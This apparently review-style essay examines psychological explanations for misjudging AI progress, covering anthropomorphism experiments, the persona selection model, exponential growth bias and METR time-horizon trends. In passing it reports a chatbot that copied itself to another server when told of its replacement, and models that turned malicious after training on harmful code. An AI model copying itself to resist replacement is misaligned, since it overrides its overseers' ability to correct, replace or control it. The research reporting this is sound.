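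In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults, varying an AI's agency and experience separately. Participants read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time, and it once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for example to future generations, and said whether they would support bans on advanced AI.

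The table gives effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread within a group. For the last two experiments, *d* is an approximate conversion from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy and perceived harm | Autonomy and support for bans | Sentience and perceived harm | Sentience and support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
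| 1 | 254 | higher (0.28) | no clear effect | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | higher (0.32) | higher (0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | higher (0.24) | no clear effect | no clear effect | lower (0.15) |
| 4 | 1,451 | higher (0.11) | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm in every experiment, but only slightly, and least in the largest one. With a *d* of 0.28, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would rate the harm higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With a *d* of 0.11, the figure is 53%. The descriptions had a much larger effect on how autonomous Corion seemed. In the first experiment, people rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 after reading the autonomous version and at 12 after reading the other.

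The effect of sentience was inconsistent. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may fear a sentient machine when they assume that it also acts on its own. In the second experiment, which didn't mention autonomy, the sentient description raised Corion's autonomy rating by about 37 points. The third experiment described the two traits separately, and sentience no longer affected perceived harm. But ChatGPT came out between the two experiments, so a change in the news about AI could also explain the difference.

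Even the effect of autonomy may not be a bias. Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals, which would make a real system harder to control, so it is reasonable to find Corion more threatening. To show that people project human ambitions onto a machine, an experimenter would have to make the AI seem more human without adding information about what it can do.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to this by changing the wording and keeping the substance the same. They analysed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody understood how the models "think" and make decisions, while the other said that nobody understood the "mechanisms" behind them. Before and after reading, people answered questions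 such as whether humans might lose the ability to switch off advanced AI.

Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control. For language models alone, the result for fear of losing control was inconclusive.

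These results are evidence against a large, immediate effect of human-like words, but the words may not have changed how people pictured AI. People who read a human-like description of language models showed no greater shift towards describing a chatbot in human terms than people who read a plain one, with a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of no difference. The wording also had little effect on whether people expected AI to replace human experts. That is some evidence against Mitchell's worry as it applies to the public, though she was mainly concerned about researchers, who use such words for years.

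Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. But the articles didn't clearly change their answers about losing control, so it would be surprising if a change of vocabulary had done so. They also used more human terms for the chatbot afterwards, which might mean that fear leads people to anthropomorphise AI and not the other way round. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, slightly lower than another they call weak, and these readers had no comparison group.

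Trust follows a different pattern. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and let them change their own answers. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states. Their average ratings were 59 out of 100 for states related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for states related to experience, such as fear and happiness. People who rated its intelligence ten points higher switched to its answer roughly three percentage points more often, while those who attributed more feeling to it switched slightly less often.

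Seeing agency in AI therefore goes with somewhat more fear in one setting and more reliance in another. Both can be true, since someone can trust a capable adviser on population figures and still worry about what it could do with more power. But the ChatGPT study is correlational, so seeing agency in the chatbot may not have caused the trust.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, during which the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. People who used more human-like metaphors tended to trust AI more, while those who called it a thief trusted it less. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries talked to a real chatbot. Making the chatbot more human-like led people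 to anthropomorphise it more in every country, but it raised trust or engagement only in some and lowered them in others.

These studies don't support the general claim that a more human picture of AI makes people fear it, though Pinker and LeCun may be right about how some people imagine a robot uprising. Many people seem to picture something closer to a helpful colleague, which could just as easily lead them to underestimate AI, as Yudkowsky thought.

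### Machines trained on human writing

So far, both sides have treated anthropomorphism as an error. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was based on ancestry, but language models can come to resemble us without shared ancestry, by learning from what people have written.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, explain how this might work in *The Persona Selection Model*. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Representing what a person in a story or an online argument knows, wants and feels helps the model predict what that person will say next, so it learns to simulate many characters. In later training, developers bring out and refine one of them, the Assistant. Chatbot users interact with this character, much as a theatre audience watches Hamlet and not the actor. Marks and colleagues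 therefore recommend reasoning about an AI's psychology in human terms.

Some of the human-like behaviour is deliberate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, but it also describes behaviour that nobody would have trained on purpose. Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Claude has no body, but nearly everyone who offers to deliver snacks in its training text does.

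The best evidence that people can predict an AI's behaviour by thinking of it as human-like comes from models that developers trained to write harmful code. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) summarises the result. The models began to behave maliciously in other ways when the training examples gave no reason for the harmful code, but not when the examples included a request for it. Someone who thought of the model as a person would expect this difference, because a programmer who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, whereas one who writes harmful code on request may be teaching a class. Thinking of the model as a rigid machine would instead lead someone to expect the same bad code in both cases and no change elsewhere. Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model after such results were known, though, so it still needs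 to be tested on new predictions.

In other cases, people are wrong to expect a language model to behave like a person. GPT-4o was trained on human text, yet participants in He and colleagues' experiment expected its economic choices to be much more human than they were. *The Embodied Hijack* cites findings that people take fluent writing as a sign of understanding, even when the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggests that it doesn't understand. That inference is fairly reliable for people, who can seldom write fluently about something they don't understand at all.

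An AI's character may also be less stable than a person's. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside models that control traits such as flattery and a tendency to make up facts, but the company says the source of these traits is "poorly understood". *LLMs roleplay characters*, a commentary on the persona model, adds that the Assistant is an odd character with little detail. When developers introduced the first proper chatbot, the training text didn't describe such a character, so the model had to infer what sort of person would talk like the Assistant.

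*Three frameworks for AI mentality* counts whether language models have anything like a mind among the central open questions in cognitive science. Forecasters don't need the answer to use a human-like model of the Assistant. Such a model is useful if it predicts what the Assistant does, just as "chase" was a useful word for the movements of Heider and Simmel's triangles.

The persona research weakens Yudkowsky's 2008 argument as it applies to an AI's motives and manner. He was right that an AI needn't resemble us, but today's systems do in some respects because they learn from human text, even though they share no ancestry with us. Calling a forecast anthropomorphic is therefore no longer enough to dismiss it. A critic also has to ask whether a model could pick up the trait from text and whether later training has changed it.

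LeCun and Zador's argument has the same weakness. They inferred that AI would lack a drive for dominance because it never evolved one, but a model trained on text about tyrants can imitate one without having evolved. Its training text may also include the science fiction that LeCun blames for frightening people. Because of this possibility, Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. In a 2025 lecture described by Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton talked about a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server. It could have done so because a deleted chatbot can't finish its task, or because it was imitating computers in stories. We can't tell which from the behaviour alone, but neither explanation requires an evolved survival instinct.

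Yudkowsky's argument holds up much better for how fast an AI works, which matters more to an intelligence explosion. A model can learn from human writing to write that it is tired or needs a week to think, but its speed depends on the hardware. Someone could correctly predict that an AI doing research will be polite, curious and a little too eager to please, and still badly misjudge how much research it will finish in a week.

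## Extrapolating growth and resisting unwelcome results

Someone who knows exactly how much research an AI can finish in a week, and how quickly that amount is rising, can still misjudge where the rise will lead. Psychologists have found that people are bad at extrapolating compound growth, and several writers use this to explain why people underestimate AI. Another explanation is that people see where the growth leads but refuse to believe it because they don't like it.

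### Straight-line guesses about compound growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate compounding growth by treating it as closer to a straight line. *Intuition and exponential growth* illustrates it with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked for a reward of one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The request sounds modest, but the 64th square alone would need about nine quintillion grains.

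Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria began the research on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth in 1975. They showed people a series of numbers or a graph that grew exponentially, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes later studies that found the same error with a question about duckweed spreading over a pond, when people earned money for correct answers, and among people with more mathematical training. People who consistently assume linear growth are also especially confident in their forecasts. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) calls the evidence for the bias "wide and robust".

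In 2016 the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff described the bias with a formula. If something starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate *i* for *T* periods, the size a person expects is

(1 + α*i*)^*T* + (1 − α)*iT*

where α measures how well the person understands compounding. With α = 1, the second term disappears and the answer is correct. With α = 0, the formula reduces to 1 + *iT*, a straight line. For a quantity that doubles five times (*i* = 1, *T* = 5), the correct answer is 32, the straight line gives 6, and someone halfway between, with α = ½, expects about 10. Over a single period, the formula gives 1 + *i* whatever α is, because there is nothing yet to compound. The bias needs several periods to build up.

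For *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), a dissertation on how people judge AI progress, Meikle asked 455 Americans to imagine $1 in a bank at one of six interest rates and to guess, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. The table covers the four lower rates.

| Yearly growth | Correct after 20 years | Straight line after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct after 40 years | Guessed too low |
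|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | $6 | 80% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $11 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | $21 | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At 10% growth over 20 years, just over six in ten people guessed too low. At 50%, nearly everyone did, and the median error was $3,285, so a typical guess was around $40. That is well above what linear growth would give but only about 1% of the right answer. People evidently know that compound growth speeds up but have little idea how much.

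The experiment measures intuition because the participants weren't allowed to calculate, whereas professional forecasters can use a spreadsheet. Meikle mentions biochemists who projected exponential growth correctly. In 1990 they set out to transcribe the human genome within 15 years, although they had managed only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace it would have taken thousands of years, but they expected computing to keep improving exponentially, and they finished in 13. If their output had doubled every year, they would have finished in the thirteenth year.

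### Correcting the bias in the pandemic

Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies in the United States in the second half of March 2020, when coronavirus cases there were doubling about every three days. In the first study, people guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line that was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46%.

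In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, whereas cases double every three days. Compared with people who had not read the sentences, they made guesses that curved upward more, though still not enough, and they supported social distancing more. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then guessed the number 15 days later. Those who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed the final number directly. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more, and a statistical analysis suggested that their higher estimates accounted for the difference.

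*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a research note from Germany, likewise reports that a short educational prompt can weaken the bias and increase approval of such measures. Researchers studying the pandemic therefore had all three kinds of evidence needed to show a bias: case counts to check the guesses against, an error in the relevant judgement, and a change of opinion once they corrected the error. Earlier experimenters had found the bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people learned more easily during the pandemic because the danger was personal and constantly in the news.

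The way a chart presents growth also affects how people read it. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Charts of AI progress often use this scale. *Highlights in psychology*, an editorial, summarises a study by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues on how people read both kinds of scale. People made more mistakes describing a graph with a logarithmic scale, but they were more likely to misjudge where exponential growth was heading on an ordinary one. A brief mathematics lesson reduced both problems.

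The pandemic also shows how compounding can mislead, even though a straight-line forecast would have been wrong in March 2020. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases at the end of that month. If they had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 6.4 million by mid-April, but the confirmed total didn't reach that number until September. Growth slowed partly because people stayed at home, which was the purpose of the warnings. Correcting the bias helps people see what a growth rate implies, but they still have to judge how long the rate will last.

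### Growth that is faster than exponential

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. An intelligence explosion might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, as in the rows of the earlier table where *q* is below 1.

Suppose AI's ability doubles after 12 months, again after another 6, again after 3, and again after 1½. After 22½ months, it is 16 times its starting level. A person who saw the first doubling and extended it in a straight line would expect 2.9 times the starting level by then. A person who correctly compounded one doubling every 12 months would expect 3.7 times. The second person has no exponential growth bias but still underestimates the result by a factor of more than four.

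Exponential growth bias can therefore explain only part of any failure to foresee an intelligence explosion. Most of the error in this example comes from assuming that the doubling time stays the same. People might assume this out of habit, or because they have thought it through and expect research to get harder as AI gets better at it.

### A year of longer time horizons

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". It points out that METR's time horizon has doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year. We can test the paper's suggestion with METR's figures by calculating what share of a real surprise straight-line thinking can explain.

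METR puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes for a 50% success rate. METR's doubling time is 207 days, which gives 365 / 207 = 1.76 doublings a year. Someone who compounded correctly would have expected a horizon of 60 × 2^1.76 = 204 minutes in February 2026, while someone who added 60 minutes every 207 days would have expected 166 minutes.

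METR later estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, or 720 minutes. The straight-line forecast was 554 minutes too low, and assuming compound growth instead would have reduced that error by only 38 minutes, or 7%. A straight-line forecast that simply repeated the previous year's gain would have been even lower. On the same trend, the horizon had risen from about 18 minutes to 60, so the forecast would be 102 minutes. Assuming compound growth would then reduce the error by 16%.

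Nearly all the rest of the error comes from the doubling time. To get from 60 minutes to 720 in a year, the horizon had to double about every 100 days. People who correctly extrapolated the long-run trend were therefore almost as surprised as people who assumed linear growth.

METR changed its methods during this period, which makes the comparison less exact. In January 2026 it released a revised version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, with a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected an assumption in its model, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%. Neither change is nearly large enough to explain the difference between 204 minutes and 720 minutes (12 hours). The faster rate was also inaccurate and overestimated growth, since doubling every 89 days would have taken the horizon from 60 minutes to about 17 hours.

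Over longer periods, straight-line thinking matters much more. The table continues both forecasts from 60 minutes at the 207-day rate.

| Years ahead | Straight line | Compounded | Compounded forecast is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 4.5 hours | 11.5 hours | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 6.3 hours | 39 hours | 6 times |
| 5 | 9.8 hours | 451 hours | 46 times |

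After five years, one forecaster expects AI to complete a long day's work and the other expects about eleven weeks' work. Exponential growth bias could affect opinions about recursive self-improvement through this difference, because an AI that can only do a day's work at a time needs people to plan the research. People who expect next year's models to be only a little better may be roughly right about next year but greatly underestimate what models will do by 2030.

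But the further the figures are compounded, the more they depend on an assumption. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extrapolates to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". On METR's January 2026 figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, that would be a time horizon of about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. This would be remarkable, but whether it makes the AI 5,000 times as capable depends on the scale one chooses. The paper cautions that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

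### Whether the curve is levelling off

Exponential growth in the real world eventually stops, but a curve that will level off looks almost exponential at first. Suppose a quantity follows a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, and starts at 1% of that ceiling. While an exponential rises through 1, 2, 4 and 8%, the sigmoid rises through 1, 2, 3.9 and 7.5%. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to distinguish the two. The difference becomes obvious only later, when the exponential reaches 64% and the sigmoid 39%.

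Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data may already show this levelling off. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point, after which each month adds less than the month before, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid but placed the inflection point far in the future.

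The difference comes partly from how each group measures a curve's errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting two minutes for a one-minute model counts as much as predicting two hours for a one-hour model. Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, so the second mistake counts 3,600 times as much as the first. Their curve therefore has to fit the last few models closely, while errors on the early ones barely matter. By their measure, the sigmoid had an error of 27 and METR's exponential 340. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because the curves were fitted to minimise different errors, and that they measured all the errors on the same data they used to fit the curves.

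To explain the shape, Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two abilities that each follow their own sigmoid. One is the base ability a language model gets from its data and size, and the other is the extra ability it gets from training to reason in steps before it answers. The fitted inflection point was November 2024 for base ability, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and June 2026 for reasoning.

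Ge and colleagues proved that a product of S-shaped curves can keep growing roughly exponentially as long as a new curve takes off whenever an old one levels off, and that it flattens after the last one. On this view, someone who extends METR's trend is assuming that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving. Whether they will is a question about AI research, and Ge and colleagues say that no one can answer it from the data alone. Believers in an intelligence explosion could accept all of this and reply that AI will help find the breakthroughs.

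The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) dismissed the paper as an amusing case of "exponential blindness". It claimed that the new models OpenAI and Anthropic released on the same day had debunked the paper "in real time".

The later data count heavily against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice that month's horizon. METR's revised horizon for GPT-5, which was released that August, was 214 minutes. If the June horizon was no higher than that, the ceiling would be at most about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within days of the paper, and in May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

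The two-part model is harder to dismiss. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and flattened only after that, so continued growth in February didn't contradict it. The forecast probably underestimated the February model, as METR's long-run trend did. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its horizons can't show whether growth has slowed since July.

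"Exponential blindness" also seems to be the wrong explanation. Exponential growth bias is an error people make when they guess without calculating, but Ge and colleagues fitted several curves, published their code and called continued exponential growth plausible. They may have weighted the data poorly, and the simple sigmoid failed its first test, but critics can show this without making claims about their psychology.

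### What people expect of a learner

People might also expect AI to level off because human learners do. In *Thinking about doing*, Zhang, McDougle and Leonard studied a new hand-eye coordination task called Lollitoss. People who practised it improved quickly and then levelled off. When asked to predict learners' performance on each trial, other people correctly predicted this pattern but expected learners to start out better than they did.

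Psychologists also call this kind of learning exponential, because the gap between a learner's score and their best possible score shrinks by a constant proportion, like the AI error rate that halved every year in the earlier example. People who predict this curve correctly understand something about exponential change, at least when the change slows over time.

Someone who thinks of AI as a learner may therefore expect its early gains to be the largest. This would be a different error from exponential growth bias, and lessons in compound interest wouldn't correct it. It would also be a form of anthropomorphism, since it applies a pattern known from people to AI. A single AI model may well improve this way on a single task, but AI companies keep replacing their models with new ones. Zhang and colleagues asked about people practising a game, so it is still a guess that anyone applies the pattern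 to AI research.

### Experiments on forecasts of AI

The most direct test of these explanations on AI is Meikle and Bonner's short 2024 article *Unaware and Unaccepting*, which reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, the experiments showed that people tend to underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that they reject the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves.

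The university's announcement quotes Meikle asking whether people would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and gives the value of the penny as "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much, so the error is itself an example of the bias.

Meikle had tested the same two ideas in six studies for a dissertation whose committee Bonner chaired. The results were more mixed than the announcement suggests.

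In the first study, in September 2017, 213 people estimated the year in which computers would complete, or had already completed, various tasks. Meikle classed four of the tasks as already done.

| Task | Year done, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a person at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
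| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

People clearly underestimated what AI could do, but they could have done so without misjudging any growth curve. A poker program called Libratus had beaten four professionals earlier that year, and anyone who missed the news would probably have named a later date. One of Meikle's own dates is also doubtful, because the claim about cancer appears to rest on a television report about how often IBM's Watson recommended the same treatments as doctors.

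The second study tested the explanation better and found evidence against it. Meikle asked 388 members of the public questions that earlier researchers had put to AI experts. He predicted that the public would expect slower progress than the experts, but they expected faster progress. The public's median date for a 50% chance of machines that can do most human professions was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour's typed conversation, the dates were 2030 and 2040. If exponential growth bias were the main influence on these forecasts, people who knew less about AI's growth should have given later dates. But experts can be biased too, so the public's dates could still have been too late.

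Meikle also recalls asking Stuart Russell when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell replied that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030, and said he was more pessimistic than most experts. Meikle used this to show how surprised the public would be. In 2026 self-driving cars still drive only a tiny share of those miles, so on this question the public's slower expectations were more accurate than most experts'.

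The fourth study tested whether people reject what follows from their own answers.

1. Each of 802 participants chose how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or computers than humans, from options between 100 times and a million times.
2. They chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from options between 1% and 250%.
3. Meikle's program compounded their answers over 50 years. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent, and that computers improve by 50% a year, read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years.
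4. They rated their agreement with that result from 1 to 7.

Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Meikle reasoned that people wouldn't mind computers outdoing chimpanzees, so any lower agreement about humans would be a sign of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Average agreement was 4.54 for chimpanzees and 4.29 for humans. Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.89 for chimpanzees and 4.31 for humans.

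The first difference is about 0.16 of the typical spread in answers and the second about 0.36, so people do seem somewhat more reluctant when humans are the ones overtaken. But both averages for humans are above 4, the midpoint of the scale. On balance, people were slightly inclined to accept that computers would leave humans far behind, so it is an exaggeration to say they rejected it.

People who rejected the result may also have had a good reason. Meikle asked how fast computers improve now, then applied that rate for 50 years. An answer of 100% a year therefore implied that computers would improve by a factor of about a quadrillion. Someone can believe that computers are getting twice as intelligent every year and sensibly doubt that this will continue for 50 years. This would explain low agreement in general, but not why agreement was lower for humans than for chimpanzees.

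### Not wanting it to be true

Meikle's last two studies varied how pleasant the future sounded. In the fifth study, 639 people rated how much they agreed with statements such as that by 2060 computers and robots will be able to do most tasks humans can do today. One group read the statement with nothing added. A second group also read that people would be free to pursue their passions, and a third that there would be mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain version, 4.15 for the pleasant one and 3.66 for the unpleasant one.

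Motivated reasoning would produce this result, but so could ordinary reasoning. A person may expect machines to do most tasks but doubt, as many economists do, that this would lead to mass unemployment. That person should agree less with the third version even if they have no feelings about it. The pleasant ending didn't raise agreement above the level for the plain version, so there was no sign that people believed in rapid progress because it appealed to them.

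The sixth study combined the two explanations. Its 909 participants read that computers would assist or replace people in a growing number of jobs. The number rose by a fixed 50,000 a year for some participants, by 10% a year for others and by 50% a year for the rest. They then rated how much they agreed that computers would do this in essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth rate. Agreement averaged 4.09 when the result was prosperity and 3.48 when it was poverty. It was also slightly lower for the fastest growth (3.63) than for the slowest (3.99), even though the total growing at 50% a year would pass the scenario's 125 million jobs by 2038, 17 years before the date participants were given.

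Meikle expected the two biases to reinforce each other, with people resisting fast growth most when they disliked the outcome. He found no clear sign of this, though the sample may have been too small to detect it. If disliking the outcome doesn't make people worse at extrapolating growth, then teaching them about compounding and reassuring them about the outcome would each address only one of the biases.

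The pandemic studies raise the same difficulty about motives. Lammers and colleagues found that conservatives underestimated the growth in cases more than liberals did. They attribute the difference to President Trump's public remarks, and people who hear different information will reach different conclusions even without wishful thinking. Another possible explanation is that conservatives liked the implications of lockdown less.

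Meikle compares the reluctance about AI to underestimating one's own risk of illness. Someone with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer might put it at 20%, because they feel healthy and don't want to get it. Psychologists call this *optimism bias*, and many studies report that people think they are less likely than their peers to get ill, divorce or have a car accident. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that the usual way of measuring it can find optimism where there is none. If 10 people in 100 will get a disease and everyone knows their own fate, 90 will correctly say that their risk is below average and 10 that it is above. The group will then look optimistic even though every answer is correct.

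This criticism makes the standard studies a weak basis for claims about AI, though people may still be optimistic. The studies also compare a person's risk with other people's, whereas an intelligence explosion would affect everyone. This kind of optimism could more easily lead a developer to believe their own system is safer than a rival's.

The same is true of several other biases that people cite in discussions of AI risk. Presson and Benassi's 1996 review of 53 experiments found an *illusion of control*, the tendency to overrate one's influence over an outcome. Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found that people come to like things simply by seeing them often. Teams that have put a lot of work into a failing project tend to commit even more to it. All of these could lead engineers to trust a dangerous system they had built, but none gives them a reason to expect slow progress.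 *Scope insensitivity* makes people respond similarly to amounts that differ by orders of magnitude, so someone might treat a tenfold and a thousandfold acceleration alike, overestimating the first or underestimating the second.

Motivated reasoning could also affect people who believe in rapid self-improvement. Someone who hopes that AI will cure their illness has a motive to believe the cure will come soon. Wishful thinking is a less natural explanation for people who expect an intelligence explosion and dread it, though they may have other motives, such as wanting their work to matter. Meikle's experiments varied only how attractive the outcome was and shifted average agreement by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Nobody has shown that wishes of either kind explain much of the disagreement among people who have studied the question.

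## Ridicule, professional norms and incentives

The reactions of colleagues, reviewers and employers can affect what people who study AI believe, or at least what they say. Writers on AI risk have proposed four ways this could make people doubt rapid self-improvement. People dismiss the idea because it sounds like science fiction. Failed promises have taught AI researchers to be cautious. People see that everyone around them is calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. And some conclusions are better than others for a person's income and status.

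### Dismissing an idea because it sounds absurd

People often reject a claim just because it sounds absurd, a shortcut that Yudkowsky calls the *absurdity heuristic*. It usually works, since most claims that sound like science fiction are false, and nobody has time to investigate them all. If 5% of such claims turn out to be true, people should give a new one a probability of about 5% before looking at the evidence. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would then raise the odds from 5:95 to 50:95, a probability of 34%. The shortcut becomes a bias when it stops people from looking at the evidence, so that they stay at 5%.

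AI researchers have associated the intelligence explosion with science fiction. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to the conclusions quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), the panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. But its members had also reviewed earlier writing on the subject, so we can't tell how much the association with science fiction contributed to their doubt.

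Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous, collected dozens of dismissive labels from critics, including "magical thinking", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "nerd Apocalypse". These labels show that people ridicule the subject, but not that ridicule changes anyone's mind. Most of them also concern fears about AI, and someone can mock those fears while expecting AI to improve very quickly.

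Believers use dismissive labels too. Yampolskiy calls people who reject all concern about AI "AI Risk Deniers" and compares them to people who deny climate change. He defines denial as contradicting a scientific consensus, but he means the consensus of the AI safety community, many of whose members presumably joined because they were already worried. He discounts the views of people outside AI, and of most AI researchers, because they don't specialise in safety, which leaves mainly people who already agree with him. He accepts that "scepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligent systems, since nobody can test them yet.

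In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most lay people and policymakers haven't heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He designed a campaign to tell politicians about both, and he thinks AI policy organisations worry too much about looking respectable. If he is right, fear of ridicule does more to explain why experts keep quiet than why the public doubts them.

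### Failed promises

AI researchers have a more specific reason to avoid bold claims. After the field failed to deliver on its early promises, governments and companies cut funding sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods researchers call *AI winters*. Researchers who make extravagant forecasts therefore risk their colleagues' grants as well as their own reputations, because funders could cut back again if the field disappoints them.

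This can make researchers sound more doubtful than they are. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will do most AI research within ten years. If she publicly forecasts that it will, she has a 70% chance of being wrong. If she says it is further away, she has only a 30% chance of being wrong, and if she is, most of her colleagues will have made the same mistake. Unless people admire bold forecasts that come true much more than they mock those that fail, she has good reason to say it is further away. An anonymous survey could still reveal her private estimate of 30%.

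In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky lists bad feelings about AI winters among the barriers to saying that AGI might be near. He also notes that prominent researchers often argue that AGI must be far away because their work is harder than the public realises. He thinks this difficulty is weak evidence about timing, because researchers at the frontier always find their work hard. He estimated that in 2017 one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier, yet researchers at the frontier were still struggling, now with different problems.

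Such caution becomes a bias only if researchers discount every new forecast by the same amount, however much better the systems have become.

### Twenty-five interviews

The most direct evidence about these pressures comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofit organisations.

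Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this doesn't mean that all 20 expected an intelligence explosion. The most common concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would worsen every other risk from AI. In 17 interviews, people worried that society wouldn't be able to keep up. Six mentioned that one company or country might gain too much power, and another six that people might lose their jobs or importance.

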